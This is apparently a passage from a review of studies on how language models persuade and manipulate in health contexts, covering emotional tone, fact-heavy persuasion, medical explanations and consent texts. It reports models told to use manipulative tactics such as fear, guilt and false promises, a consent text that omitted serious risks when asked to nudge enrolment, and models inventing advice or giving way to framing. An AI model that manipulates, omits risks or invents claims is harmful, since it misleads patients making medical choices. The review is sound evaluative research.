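| Public policy | 31.5% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
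| Finance | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Health | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |

Relative to the cards, the model had the least effect in health. This doesn't show that people are especially hard to manipulate about their health, because the health cards were unusually effective, as the researchers acknowledge, and the manipulative model got a larger share of people to switch in health than in public policy. It is probably easier to change someone's mind about a supplement they have just learned about than about a policy they have followed for years.

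Health was also the only domain in which telling the model to manipulate clearly increased the number of people who switched. In policy and finance, the model did about as well when it was given only a goal. The health result is the best evidence in the study that manipulative tactics make the model more persuasive, so it gives some support to the hope that banning them would make health chatbots safer.

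The extra switching need not have come from emotional tone. The tactics the study tracks include false promises and invented deadlines as well as appeals to fear and guilt, and only the model given just a goal was told not to deceive. The order to manipulate may also have worked partly by making the model less tedious to talk to. People in the health experiment rated the model with only a goal at 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and 2.71 for being helpful, compared with 3.32 and 3.16 for the manipulative version, though they found both repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

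The absence of a clear effect on spending is less reassuring than it looks, because the measure shows whether a conversation made people readier to buy a supplement but can't detect steering from one supplement to another. People were offered a trial of whichever supplement they had finally chosen, so someone who switched sleep tablets and bought the new one counted the same as someone who bought their original favourite. If the manipulative model changed more preferences while the number of buyers stayed about the same, it may well have changed which product they bought.

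In all three groups, participants in India were more willing than those in Britain or the United States to give up money or see an adviser, even though fewer of them strengthened their preference. Hospitals therefore shouldn't assume that results from another country apply to their own patients.

### Fear, guilt and the model's instructions

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, but only in the public-policy conversations, so there are no equivalent figures for the conversations about supplements. They used another language model to score the replies and had checked its scoring only on public policy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when they instructed the model to manipulate and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

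The definition of an appeal to fear usefully covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so an honest warning that chest pain can mean a heart attack wouldn't count. The scoring model applied this definition with about 95% accuracy to clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched the judgement of ordinary raters only 57% of the time on a harder set. The percentages it produced are therefore best read as rough estimates.

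People changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more in conversations where it attacked an out-group or tried to make them doubt their usual sources of information. One hopeful explanation is that people notice appeals to fear and guilt and resist them, as Blumenthal-Barby suggests they can when an influence openly counters reason. Another is that people's resistance came first, and the model may have turned to fear because its other arguments were failing. The researchers present these correlations as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

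Even if the backfire effect in politics is real, it might not carry over to medicine. Someone arguing about high-speed rail can dismiss a scare story and lose nothing. A person just diagnosed with cancer has much better reason to think the danger is real, and is less able to judge whether a chatbot is exaggerating it. An appeal that fails to persuade is still a process harm.

The researchers ran another test on public policy, this time with simulated users. The scoring model flagged manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a persuasive goal and 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. Simulated conversations differ from real ones, but the drop from 22.3% to 1.9% suggests that the goal matters a great deal. A developer who removes every mention of fear from a prompt could still get some scaremongering if the prompt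 asks the model to increase bookings.

### Persuasion through many facts

Chatbots may persuade mainly by means other than fear and guilt. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The model tried to move them towards a particular position, using one of eight strategies. These included storytelling, moral arguments and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's own experiences and listens without judging. Another was simply to provide plenty of facts and evidence.

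The models were most persuasive when instructed to give information. This shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, the strategy closest to empathy, was less persuasive than no particular strategy. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions tested.

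The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other strategies but only 62% of the time when its strategy was to be informative. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making many claims rather than a source of persuasiveness, since a model instructed to fabricate information was no more persuasive. But a false claim about an operation can still harm a patient, even if a true one would have been just as convincing.

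Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took around 95 seconds over each. The AI systems wrote nearly 300 words in under a second and were more persuasive, even after the debaters had spent hours practising against them. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

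The limit cut the average number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. People also rated their partner about 12 points lower out of 100 for strong arguments and for learning something, and about 7 points lower for feeling understood. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limit reduced persuasion mainly by removing information. That's reasonable, but because people felt less understood, the experiment didn't hold warmth constant, and the loss of warmth could explain some of the lost persuasion.

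People were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no bearing on whether people felt that the partner had made things up. The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading is reassuring in politics, where people can change their minds before the next election, but it is little help to someone who has already had an operation.

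Facts have less of an advantage when the goal is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions. The second of their two studies compared eight strategies, including one that used vivid imagery to arouse empathy and outrage and one that asked people to imagine regretting that they hadn't acted. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with an average of about 20 for the other strategies. A model that could mix all the strategies raised signing by almost 24 points.

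Across the experimental conditions, the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on petition signing. This casts some doubt on every health experiment that measures only ratings and intentions. Agreeing to an operation is an action, and it may have more in common with signing a petition than with rating something on a slider. However, the differences between strategies were modest, and neither task closely resembles agreeing to an operation, since even signing a petition takes only a minute and is free.

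### What a check on tone would miss

Suppose a hospital screens its consent software for emotional language and approves this invented message.

> Survival is the same with both operations. Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast and most of its feeling. It leaves a smaller scar and has a shorter recovery, and most patients go home the same day. Several weeks of radiation follow. Mastectomy removes the whole breast.

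The message is unemotional, but it gives five points in favour of lumpectomy and only one, the radiation, against it. It leaves out that many women who have a mastectomy don't need radiation, and that some women need a second operation after a lumpectomy. If the political findings hold for medicine, this version could steer more women than "happily" and "sadly" would, and a filter for emotional words wouldn't flag it.

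A woman choosing between operations needs plenty of facts, so rationing them is not a good solution. Shorter and slower replies made the AI less persuasive in the debating experiments, but people also felt they had learned less, which would be a real drawback in a consent conversation.

It would be better to examine how a system selects its facts. A reviewer could take a sample of transcripts, list the claims that favour each option and check whether they are true. Counting the claims would not be enough, because one woman may care only about avoiding radiation, and requiring equal numbers would encourage padding. The patient-centred standard in Canterbury v. Spence is a better guide to what the list should include. Fixed text is also much easier to check, because an agency has to verify a leaflet only once. The government materials on HPV did at least as well as either chatbot.

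Tone can still do harm. Instructing the AI to manipulate people did change more minds in the supplement experiment, and emotional strategies were among those that got people to sign petitions. Also, almost all the evidence that facts persuade comes from strangers discussing politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, and give doctors writing to patients as an example. A patient who trusts her clinic may pay less attention to the number of arguments and more to whether the writer sounds worried.

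An experiment that varied tone and facts separately could settle much of this. People would choose between the two breast operations after reading one of four messages, each combining an even or slanted tone with a balanced or lopsided set of facts. If about half would choose lumpectomy anyway, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points from either change would require roughly 3,100 participants, slightly fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited for their work on supplements.

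## Experiments on how AI decision support words its explanations

Decision support tools usually explain their suggestions. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous, researchers can check whether an explanation improved people's decisions or only made them more likely to agree with the tool. The supplement experiment couldn't be used to distinguish these effects, because there was no correct choice between the two sleep tablets.

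### Six tones and three tasks

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, isolated tone better than most research on AI explanations. They used a language model to rewrite short explanations in six tones: neutral, formal, authoritative, casual, humorous and romantic. Each of their three tasks used five of the six. In these tasks, 292 people rated how much they wanted to see fictional films, 338 rated their agreement with one side of public controversies, and 215 predicted how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend within two years. None of the tasks was a medical decision, though one controversy was whether employers should be able to require vaccination.

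Participants judged the same items three times, first with no explanation, then with a neutral one, and finally with one in their assigned tone. A comparison group got the neutral tone again in the last round. The researchers measured how much people's answers changed between the last two rounds.

| Task | Effect of tone on everyone's answers | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Films | None detected | Older people's interest rose with a formal tone and fell with a romantic one |
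| Controversies | A humorous tone lowered agreement | None detected |
| Reoffending | None detected | The effect of tone differed between men and women |

The effects were small. On the controversies, tone accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people's agreement changed, judging by the reported test statistic. All the explanations argued for the proposal, so the humour made the argument less persuasive. Okoso and colleagues conclude that older users are more susceptible to tone, but the only statistically significant correlations with age came from the film task, in groups of 74 and 58 people, where age accounted for about 10% of the variation.

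The rewriting also changed some of the content. The humorous explanation for one 51-year-old defendant described someone "more into knitting than committing crimes", though there was nothing about knitting in the record. A more basic limitation is that the reoffending task, which comes closest to clinical decision support, can't show whether a particular tone makes bad advice easier to believe. This is because it included only defendants for whom the AI's risk score matched that of an existing scoring tool, and the analysis measured how far people's predictions moved but not in which direction.

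Okoso and colleagues expect tone to matter more in medical diagnosis, because the result affects the user personally. That's plausible, but they also cite an experiment on medical triage at home in which the AI agent's profile, rational or empathetic, made no significant difference.

### Right and wrong advice about skin

A much larger experiment tested the effect of explanations when the AI is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

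Each person judged 12 images with and without advice from an AI system that was right about 10 and wrong about 2. The advice always included the AI's answer and confidence level. Some people also saw a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the answer, some saw similar images, and some read a short explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

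| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations came with the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Neither difference from the bare answer was statistically significant by itself, but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations, by 11 points (p = 0.032). The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when they should.

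Written explanations still did best overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the AI's answer alone by about 3. Nearly all the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so the AI mostly reduced false alarms and barely changed accuracy on melanomas.

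The explanations misled people partly because the researchers had GPT-4V write reasons for whatever diagnosis a separate image model chose, right or wrong. When the image model misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson would have had trouble seeing why it wasn't conclusive. In the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that people were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had read such explanations.

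It's unclear how much of this was due to tone. Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have made the explanations sound more confident. But they didn't test a tentative version, so the medical details may have persuaded people instead. A follow-up could keep the same warning signs and change only how sure the explanation sounds.

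### Were the physicians really harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. The researchers credit the physicians' expertise, which let them check an explanation against what they already knew.

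That may be part of the reason, but physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. They also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, but the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only about a third of the time with its help. Their top three diagnoses included the right answer about 60% of the time, so some physicians seem to have ranked the AI's suggestion below their own.

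Medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more, which somewhat supports the idea that experience protects people. However, the study's measure of deference is crude. It counts people as deferential if they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such images. At an 11.5% chance of getting each one right, roughly 70% to 80% of physicians would count as deferential even without seeing the AI's advice.

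On the same measure, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion, a finding Columbia DBMI emphasises. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 points. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first is sensible, but the order made no clear difference to final accuracy in this experiment.

Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the AI's answer alone. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The explanations' one clear benefit was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

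Specialists may get more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's answer alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. Dermatologists can look at the mole and judge whether the explanation fits, which most patients reading a chatbot's reasons cannot do.

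### A system that responds to the clinician's mood

Some researchers want explanations to adapt to the emotions of the person reading them. The "empathic" system in Zhang, Bae and colleagues' *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (2026) helps clinicians interpret predictions, based on phone and fitness tracker data, about whether a cannabis user is intoxicated. It estimates the clinician's emotional state from a webcam and the wording of their questions. It keeps its explanations short unless the clinician seems stressed or uncertain, in which case it gives more detailed, step-by-step explanations in a more supportive tone.

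The study had 33 participants, of whom 20 were graduate students and only four were clinicians or medical experts. Each participant used both the empathic system and a basic version, in random order, and rated them from 1 to 10 on 20 questions. The empathic system scored higher on every question. It averaged 7.85 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.91 for the basic version, and 8.09 for the clarity of its explanations, compared with 6.39.

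Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. They did not ask participants to judge whether a cannabis user was intoxicated or test whether they could spot a wrong prediction. Both versions used the same prediction model, so the extra trust in the empathic system did not reflect better predictions.

Responding to emotion may not be why the empathic system got higher ratings. That system used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on motivational interviewing, a supportive style of counselling, whereas the basic system used standard GPT-4. Most participants reported feeling neutral with both systems, which left little emotion to respond to, and stress fell by almost the same amount with each. A fairer test would give both groups the retrained model and turn on emotion sensing for only one.

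Participants were also more satisfied with the empathic system's response time, although it had to do extra processing. This looks like the halo effect that probably raised the compassionate oncologist's ratings in Fogarty's experiment. If a pleasant manner can improve opinions of a system's speed, it could also improve opinions of its reliability.

The emotional adjustments sometimes changed the content of the replies. One participant noticed that sentiment seemed to change the output "by a large margin", and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some replies were so supportive that they didn't directly answer the clinical question. The emotion detector was right about 74% of the time when classifying a standard set of acted facial expressions as negative, neutral or positive. A doctor who frowns in concentration might therefore get a different explanation than a colleague who asks the same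 question with a neutral expression. The system does show users a summary of the emotions it detects, which is a step towards emotional transparency.

### Matching tone to a professional's self-image

Lejeune and Burnay's *When AI Changes its Tone, Does Acceptance Follow?* (2025) is a working paper that describes a planned experiment and has no results yet. Its main goal is to get hospital professionals to accept an AI's recommendations more readily, whereas Zhang and colleagues aimed to make predictions easier to understand.

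The planned study will sort professionals into eight "ego" profiles by whether they score high or low on sense of professional worth, perceived competence and standing in the hospital. Someone who scores high on all three might respond well to a collaborative, affirming tone and badly to an impersonal one. Participants will read nine messages with the same content, eight written to suit the profiles and one neutral. They will rate from 1 to 7 how appropriate each message seems and how much it deserves consideration in their professional reasoning.

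This design is a good way to isolate tone. The neutral message provides a baseline, and keeping the content constant avoids the main problem with the knee scan experiment. But the plan includes no check on whether the recommendation is right. If an affirming tone makes a confident surgeon rate a message more highly, that will count as a success even if the message recommends the wrong operation.

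Lejeune and Burnay say they want to support professional autonomy, and there is a reasonable case for their approach. The physicians in the skin study made limited use of good advice, and a doctor who dismisses a correct warning because it sounds condescending can harm a patient. Removing wording that needlessly irritates people would be sensible. Tailoring praise to a doctor's self-image is harder to defend, because the doctor's sense of status has no bearing on which treatment is better. It also resembles what Klenk calls manipulation, since the designers would choose the tone to increase acceptance rather than to help the doctor see the reasons.

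### Acceptance and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For a question with only two possible answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole, rejecting wrong advice gives the correct answer, so

$$\text{correct answers} = \text{right advice accepted} + \text{wrong advice rejected}$$

Suppose a doctor judges 100 moles with the help of an AI system that judges 80 of them correctly. The system can explain its answers in three ways.

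| Explanation | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 | 6 | 70 | 78 |
| Warm and confident | 70 | 16 | 86 | 74 |
| Open about its doubts | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

The warm and confident explanation gets the most acceptance and the fewest correct answers. A hospital that measured only acceptance would choose it, although the explanation that states its uncertainty leads to 14 more correct answers. Trust ratings also don't show whether an explanation leads to correct answers. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but extra trust is useful only if dermatologists trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

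Accepting more of a system's advice can still raise accuracy when the system is usually right. A doctor who accepted all the advice in the example would get 80 answers correct, two more than with the plain explanation. The laypeople in the skin study benefited in much the same way. But a doctor who accepts everything can't catch any of the system's errors, including the most serious ones. A patient could die if the doctor accepts a false reassurance about a melanoma, whereas accepting a false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

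Experiments on explanations should include some wrong advice and report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. If acceptance rises only for right advice, users give more correct answers. If it rises for both, the net effect depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors cause.

When lumpectomy and mastectomy are both medically acceptable, a biopsy can't show which recommendation was right. Researchers could instead ask women about their priorities, then randomly recommend an operation that either fits those priorities or conflicts with them. A good explanation would make a woman who most wants to keep her breast more willing to accept lumpectomy, and a woman who can't manage weeks of radiation less willing. If a warmer tone made both women more willing to accept it, the tone would be influencing their choices regardless of their stated priorities.

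## Tests of the emotional language that models produce

Experiments with participants take months, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time the results appear. Testing the text itself is quicker. Researchers collect a model's replies, score the emotion in them and check whether the facts are right. These tests can show what sort of message patients are likely to read and which instructions make it worse, but they can't show what a patient would choose.

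### How chatbots sound by default

For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that physicians had answered on the telehealth website iCliniq, ten from each of ten specialties. In May 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with default settings and no special instructions. Two of the researchers labelled the sentences and phrases in every reply as neutral or as expressing anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope or sadness. They then ranked the labels in each reply by how much of the text each one covered.

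Neutral ranked first in all 100 of the physicians' replies and in 99 from each chatbot. Fear ranked first in the other two replies because the chatbot was urging the patient to get help immediately. (The paper's abstract lists anger instead of fear, apparently by mistake.) The replies differed mostly in which emotion ranked second.

| | Physicians | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
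| Compassion in second place | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Fear in second place | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Hope in second place | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| No second emotion | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Burns and colleagues counted plain warnings as fear, such as "Applying bleach to a skin lesion can be dangerous," so Gemini's figure for fear doesn't show that it was scaremongering. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, counted only exaggerated or invented dangers. A reply of nearly 900 words can also contain many more warnings than one of 200, and nobody checked whether the extra warnings were justified. The physicians' first replies were often mostly questions, which left less room for emotion of any kind.

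The labels also depend a good deal on judgement. Two coders independently labelled 50 replies, and their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.64 and 0.81. It rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 after two rounds of discussion, so the first range better indicates how closely two coders would agree without conferring.

The physicians' and chatbots' compassionate sentences differed more clearly in wording than in number. Physicians tended to write things like "I understand your concern". The chatbots usually opened with a longer emotional statement, such as "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated", and closed with another emotional appeal. Most of this language comforts the person without favouring an option. But in one example, "You're absolutely right to be concerned", the chatbot offers sympathy and also tells the patient that the danger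 is real, which it may have no way of knowing.

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) scored emotion with software instead of human coders. It compared several models' answers with expert answers to 50 questions from iCliniq and 50 from MedQuAD, a collection of explanations from the US National Institutes of Health. One classifier rated each answer from very negative to very positive, and another picked the dominant emotion from 28 labels, including "caring".

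On iCliniq, caring was the dominant emotion in 33.3% of the physicians' answers, 92% of GPT-5's and 82% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although nobody had asked either model for empathy. On MedQuAD, where the questions don't come from a patient describing a problem, caring was dominant in only 7.8% of the official answers and "approval" in 78.4%. Approval was dominant in about 92% of GPT-5's default answers. Caring became common there mainly when the researchers asked for it, reaching 76.5% when the models Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2 rewrote the official answers to improve their clarity and emotional tone.

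GPT-5 and Claude seem to use much warmer language when a patient describes a problem than when a question is worded like an encyclopaedia entry. A hospital that tests its consent software only on textbook questions could miss most of the emotional tone its patients will encounter.

Burns and colleagues found that replies to iCliniq questions were overwhelmingly neutral, while Barone and colleagues found that GPT-5's replies were overwhelmingly caring. This apparent contradiction may come from the models or the scoring, since the studies differed in both. A reply with a sympathetic opening and twenty factual sentences is neutral if each sentence counts equally, but a classifier that gives the whole text one label may well label it caring. Neither method is wrong, but a claim that chatbots are "more emotional than doctors" means little unless the scoring method is stated.

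Automatic scoring can also be badly wrong. The sentiment classifier rated 82% of Claude's default MedQuAD answers as very negative. Barone and colleagues explain that Claude often hedged when a question lacked clinical context, and that the classifier seems to have scored caution as negativity. The classifier also rated 37% of the official explanations as very negative, perhaps because serious diseases are hard to describe in pleasant-sounding words.

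When Med-PaLM 2 rewrote the official explanations, patients' average trust rating rose from 2.5 to 4.7, while experts' precision rating fell from 5.0 to 3.5. The spread of the scores suggests there were only two experts, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. The result is still a concern because patients can't easily see a loss of precision.

Patients may also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. *The Clinical Fingerprint* (Ayadi, 2026) compared physicians' answers to 200 patients with answers from three small open models. A classifier scored how certain each answer sounded, from 0 to 1, and a second program counted how often the model contradicted the physician.

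| | Certainty | Claims contradicting the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.75 | – |
| JSL-MedMNX (trained on medical text) | 0.75 | 3.05% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.73 | 6.43% |
| Mistral | 0.63 | 2.74% |

Llama sounded nearly as sure as the physicians and contradicted them most often, while Mistral hedged the most and contradicted them least. A patient who judged the two models by their confidence would have trusted the wrong one. Physicians aren't always right, and larger models may behave differently, but the comparison shows that a confident tone need not indicate reliability.

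### Three consent texts for a cancer trial

Default tone would matter less if hospitals could set the tone they wanted. In TU Braunschweig's case study *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?*, Rudra, Balke and colleagues (2026) tried to set ChatGPT-5's tone. They had it write three consent texts for a phase I cancer trial, the stage when a new drug is first tested in people. One text followed standard instructions, one had to be strictly neutral, and one had to nudge readers subtly towards enrolling. The researchers compared the texts on voluntariness, risks and discomforts, potential benefits, and scientific and social value.

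The nudged text stressed intensive monitoring, reversibility and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The standard and neutral texts included both risks.

TU Braunschweig presents this as an example of how much can change "without changing a single fact", but that is true only in the sense that every sentence in the nudged text could be true. Someone deciding whether to take an untested drug would want to know that it might cause bleeding, and under the patient-centred standard of Canterbury v. Spence a doctor would normally have to mention it. The nudged text therefore differs in content as well as tone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tone.

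The omission is still the most useful finding, because neither a filter for emotional words nor a fact-checker that verified each sentence would catch it. A reviewer would have to start from the trial's list of risks and check whether the text mentions each one.

The result also fits the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that a model's goal strongly influences how it tries to persuade. A recruiter who asks a model for gentle encouragement may get a consent form that leaves out risks, even though the recruiter did not ask for that. Chuan's prompt requested positive evidence, which is close to asking for such omissions.

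The case study is limited to one model and one trial, and no prospective participant read the texts. Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so another run might have kept the bleeding risk in the nudged text or dropped it from the standard one. Running each prompt 50 times would show how often each listed risk appears in each kind of text. The researchers' first proposed safeguard is to make neutrality the default, but the standard text disclosed the same two risks as the neutral one, so their inclusion doesn't show that asking for neutrality improved on the standard prompt.

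### Adding empathy to a doctor's message

Rudra and colleagues gave the model a persuasive aim. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested a more innocent request, to make a doctor's message more empathetic without changing its meaning. The study used 163 exchanges from a hospital's patient portal, all with men whose prostates had been removed because of cancer. The doctors' replies averaged only 66 words. Four models edited the replies, and two of them, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, also judged empathy. These two rated the edited versions more empathetic than the originals in over 90% of comparisons.

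To find out what happened to the facts, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash break each version into separate medical statements, leaving out expressions of sympathy. From "I'm sorry you're worried. Your PSA is 4.2", for example, it would keep only the result of the PSA test, a blood test used to monitor prostate cancer. It then checked the statements in each version against the other version. This gives two scores:

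$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{original facts still present after editing}}{\text{all original facts}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{facts in the edited reply that the original supports}}{\text{all facts in the edited reply}}$$

Low recall means the editing lost information, and low precision means it added information. The doctors' replies contained 934 facts. Gemini kept 91.5% of them, and 9.5% of the facts in its edited replies were new. The three smaller open models kept 78% to 80%, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their edited replies were new.

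These figures probably overstate how many facts the models lost and added. Two machine-learning researchers checked the facts that the software had flagged in replies edited by Llama 3.1. They agreed with 73% of the flagged losses and 84% of the flagged additions, and many of the rest were only changes of phrasing. By their count, Llama lost about 15% of the doctors' facts, and about 18% of the facts in its replies were new. Gemini's lead over the other models is also hard to interpret, because Gemini was both one of the models tested and the judge.

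Two urologists then read the 163 replies that Llama had edited, without seeing the automatic scores, and found possible inaccuracies or inventions in 32.

| Problem | Replies |
|---|---|
| Follow-up that the doctor hadn't suggested | 13 |
| Unsupported assumption or clinical error | 11 |
| False reassurance or needless fear | 4 |
| Unrelated advice | 4 |

Only four of the 32 problems were mainly problems of tone. More often, the model added extra help that a caring doctor might offer, without knowing whether this patient needed it. One addition recommended a bicycle seat with more cushioning, which is harmless enough. An invented suggestion to come in for another appointment is more serious, because it goes out under the doctor's name and the patient has every reason to treat it as medical advice. In that case, asking the model for empathy has changed what the patient is told to do.

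The automatic check was good at finding most of these problems but found only half of the cases of false reassurance, a figure that is uncertain because there were very few such cases. Still, a method designed to ignore emotional remarks would plausibly miss some like "there's nothing to worry about", which is both kind and a claim about the patient's health.

Luo and colleagues also changed the wording of Gemini's instruction from "empathic" to "high empathic" and then "extreme empathic". Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78, while recall stayed about the same. The number of facts in the edited replies rose from about 1.45 times the number in the originals to 2.41 times. The stronger instructions mostly added invented content and did not cause Gemini to omit more of what the doctor had written.

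This partly supports the worry, raised by the Tanco trials, that a system rewarded for seeming compassionate would learn to change what it tells patients as well as how it tells them. But the precision score doesn't measure whether the added facts made the patient's situation sound better, worse or just more complicated.

Results were worst for short replies. Mistral's precision was 0.65 when it edited short messages and 0.88 when it edited long ones, apparently because models treat a brief message as incomplete. This is a problem for hospitals because the curt replies that most need a warmer tone are also the ones to which a model is most likely to add invented details.

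The researchers tested Gemini with a refined prompt that set explicit limits on what the model could add, using questions that didn't require the patient's records. Recall rose from 0.95 to 0.99 and precision from 0.89 to 0.93, but empathy fell somewhat. Only 14 of the 163 questions were of this kind, so these gains could easily be due to chance. Replies that Gemini wrote from scratch scored about 0.4 on both measures, but this comparison is unfair. The scores measure agreement with one doctor's reply, so a different but equally correct answer would count as a failure.

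### When the patient's wording changes the answer

A model that answers every patient in the same tone could still treat them unequally if its advice depended on how hopeful or frightened they sounded. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested hopeful and doubtful versions of the same question, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" They gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials with both versions, so any difference in the answers had to come from the question or from chance. Another model then judged whether each answer implied that the treatment led to a higher, lower or similar level of the medical outcome, or left this uncertain.

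When the researchers asked the same hopeful question twice, the two answers pointed in the same direction 76.2% of the time. When they asked one hopeful and one doubtful question, agreement fell to 72.0%. This framing effect of about 4 percentage points is statistically very clear, but it is much smaller than the 24% disagreement that arose by chance between answers to the same question.

Longer conversations widened the gap. In these, the imaginary patient also mentioned a friend's experience, asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe or dangerous, and finally thanked it for a recommendation, whether or not it had made one. Agreement was 78.4% between two hopeful conversations and 70.7% between a hopeful and a doubtful one. Rewriting the questions in plain language did not clearly change the framing effect.

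Yun and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that models give in to repeated persuasion, but their main measure shows how often answers disagree, not whether they lean towards what the patient seems to expect. They also didn't compare answers to two doubtful questions. "How ineffective is X?" is an odd question, and if it produces more erratic answers, agreement would fall even if the model wasn't giving in to anyone. The questions also test framing more than tone, since none of them expresses much feeling.

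The evidence on emotion itself varies by task. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here," before questions from several standard tests, including medical licensing questions. Across six emotions and three models, accuracy on the medical questions barely changed. Making the emotion "extreme" made little difference, and on a sample of 219 questions, sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

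This is reassuring about medical knowledge, but a licensing question is very different from a conversation with a frightened patient. It gives the full clinical details and a short list of answers, one of which is correct. A model could choose the right answer every time and still describe surgery more ominously to someone who sounded terrified. Zhao and colleagues say that effects might be larger in open-ended replies and longer conversations.

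A patient's certainty may be more dangerous than their distress. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively, and recommends hedged wording. A patient who writes "my sister is sure it's just a cyst" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks whether it could be one.

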